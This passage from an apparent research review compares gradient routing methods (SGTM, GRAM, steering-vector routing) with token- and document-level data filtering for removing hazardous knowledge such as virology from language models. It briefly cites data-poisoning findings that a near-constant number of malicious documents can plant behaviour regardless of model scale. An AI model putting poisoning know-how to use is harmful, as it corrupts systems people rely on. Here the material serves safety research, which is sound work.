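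Absorption could still have an advantage because a large network may detect similarities that a small classifier misses. Absorption also does not require accepting or rejecting whole documents, so a farming paper with one dangerous paragraph could train the core on farming while that paragraph mostly trains the cluster.

Filters can also work on parts of documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) labels individual tokens using probes, small classifiers that read the internal activity of another network. The best probe was wrong about 11% of the time, and randomly flipping its labels made filtering much worse. Probes for single tokens could learn from coarse labels and generalized easily from poor ones, but probes for whole documents did not. The paper also reports that even bad classifiers can be made into good filters. Neither Shilov and colleagues nor Roland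 and colleagues compared their methods with a filter of this kind.

A fair test would give gradient routing and filtering the same labels and classifier. Gradient routing could send text that the classifier flags to the designated cluster and leave uncertain text for absorption, while the filter would discard everything above some score. The result would show how much absorption adds to a good classifier.

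### Errors from a real classifier

The Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues comes closest to this test because its labels came from a real classifier. Each article had only one topic label, so an article labelled as medicine could contain a lot of biology, and the errors were probably systematic. The strict filter also went further than the filters in the other experiments by discarding neighbouring subjects to catch biology the labels had missed.

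SGTM's stronger removal in this experiment largely answers the objection that gradient routing works only with artificial, random gaps. It also answers part of the objection about passive filters, since discarding more subjects makes the model much worse at medicine.

But many filters are possible between the weak one and the strict one. A developer could lower the score at which the classifier counts an article as biology, or delete only the biology passages from medical articles. Either might have removed more biology than the weak filter while keeping more medicine than the strict one.

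The same classifier labelled the training articles and chose the biology articles used for testing. If it consistently filed articles about epidemics under medicine, those articles would be missing from the biology test too. The experiment therefore shows that SGTM removes the biology the classifier recognizes, but it provides less evidence about the biology the classifier misses, which would matter most for a hazard.

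Shilov and colleagues argue that label accuracy will matter more as models grow. They cite data-poisoning research in which the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant with scale, so a filter for a larger model would have to miss a smaller fraction. Leakage in SGTM, by contrast, fell with scale. The poisoning research is only a loose guide, though, because planting a behaviour with a few documents is different from teaching a model virology. The leakage trend was measured only in models of up to 64 million parameters.

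### Between a seed and a full set of labels

To the extent that absorption works, supervised methods rely on some of the same unsupervised sorting that label-free methods need. In the bilingual model, most of the unlabelled Spanish still ended up in the right place. A clusterability loss doesn't determine which cluster gets which subject. A labelled seed settles this by giving one cluster an early advantage, and similar text can then go to the same cluster. The combined loss, with a labelled term and a clusterability term, would depend on the same effect because only part of the virology would be labelled.

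Label-free and labelled methods therefore differ in degree. A developer can label nothing, a few words, a sample of documents or the whole corpus, and with fewer labels, training does more of the sorting. It is still unclear how small the labelled seed can be. In the GRAM experiment, half of the virology data came to about 10 million labelled tokens, a small part of the corpus but far more than a handful of examples.

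*Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?*, an online post, replaces labels on the training data with steering vectors, which are directions in a network's internal activity that correspond to a behaviour. It uses pairs of synthetic examples to set up two adapters, one for the unwanted behaviour and one to keep. According to the post, this can work, but not yet in realistic settings.

Even a very small seed requires someone to name the hazard before training, but absorption could reduce the labelling work needed for each hazard. If a few hundred labelled documents were enough for each subject, a developer could seed clusters for dozens of subjects, leaving fewer hazards that only a label-free method could isolate.
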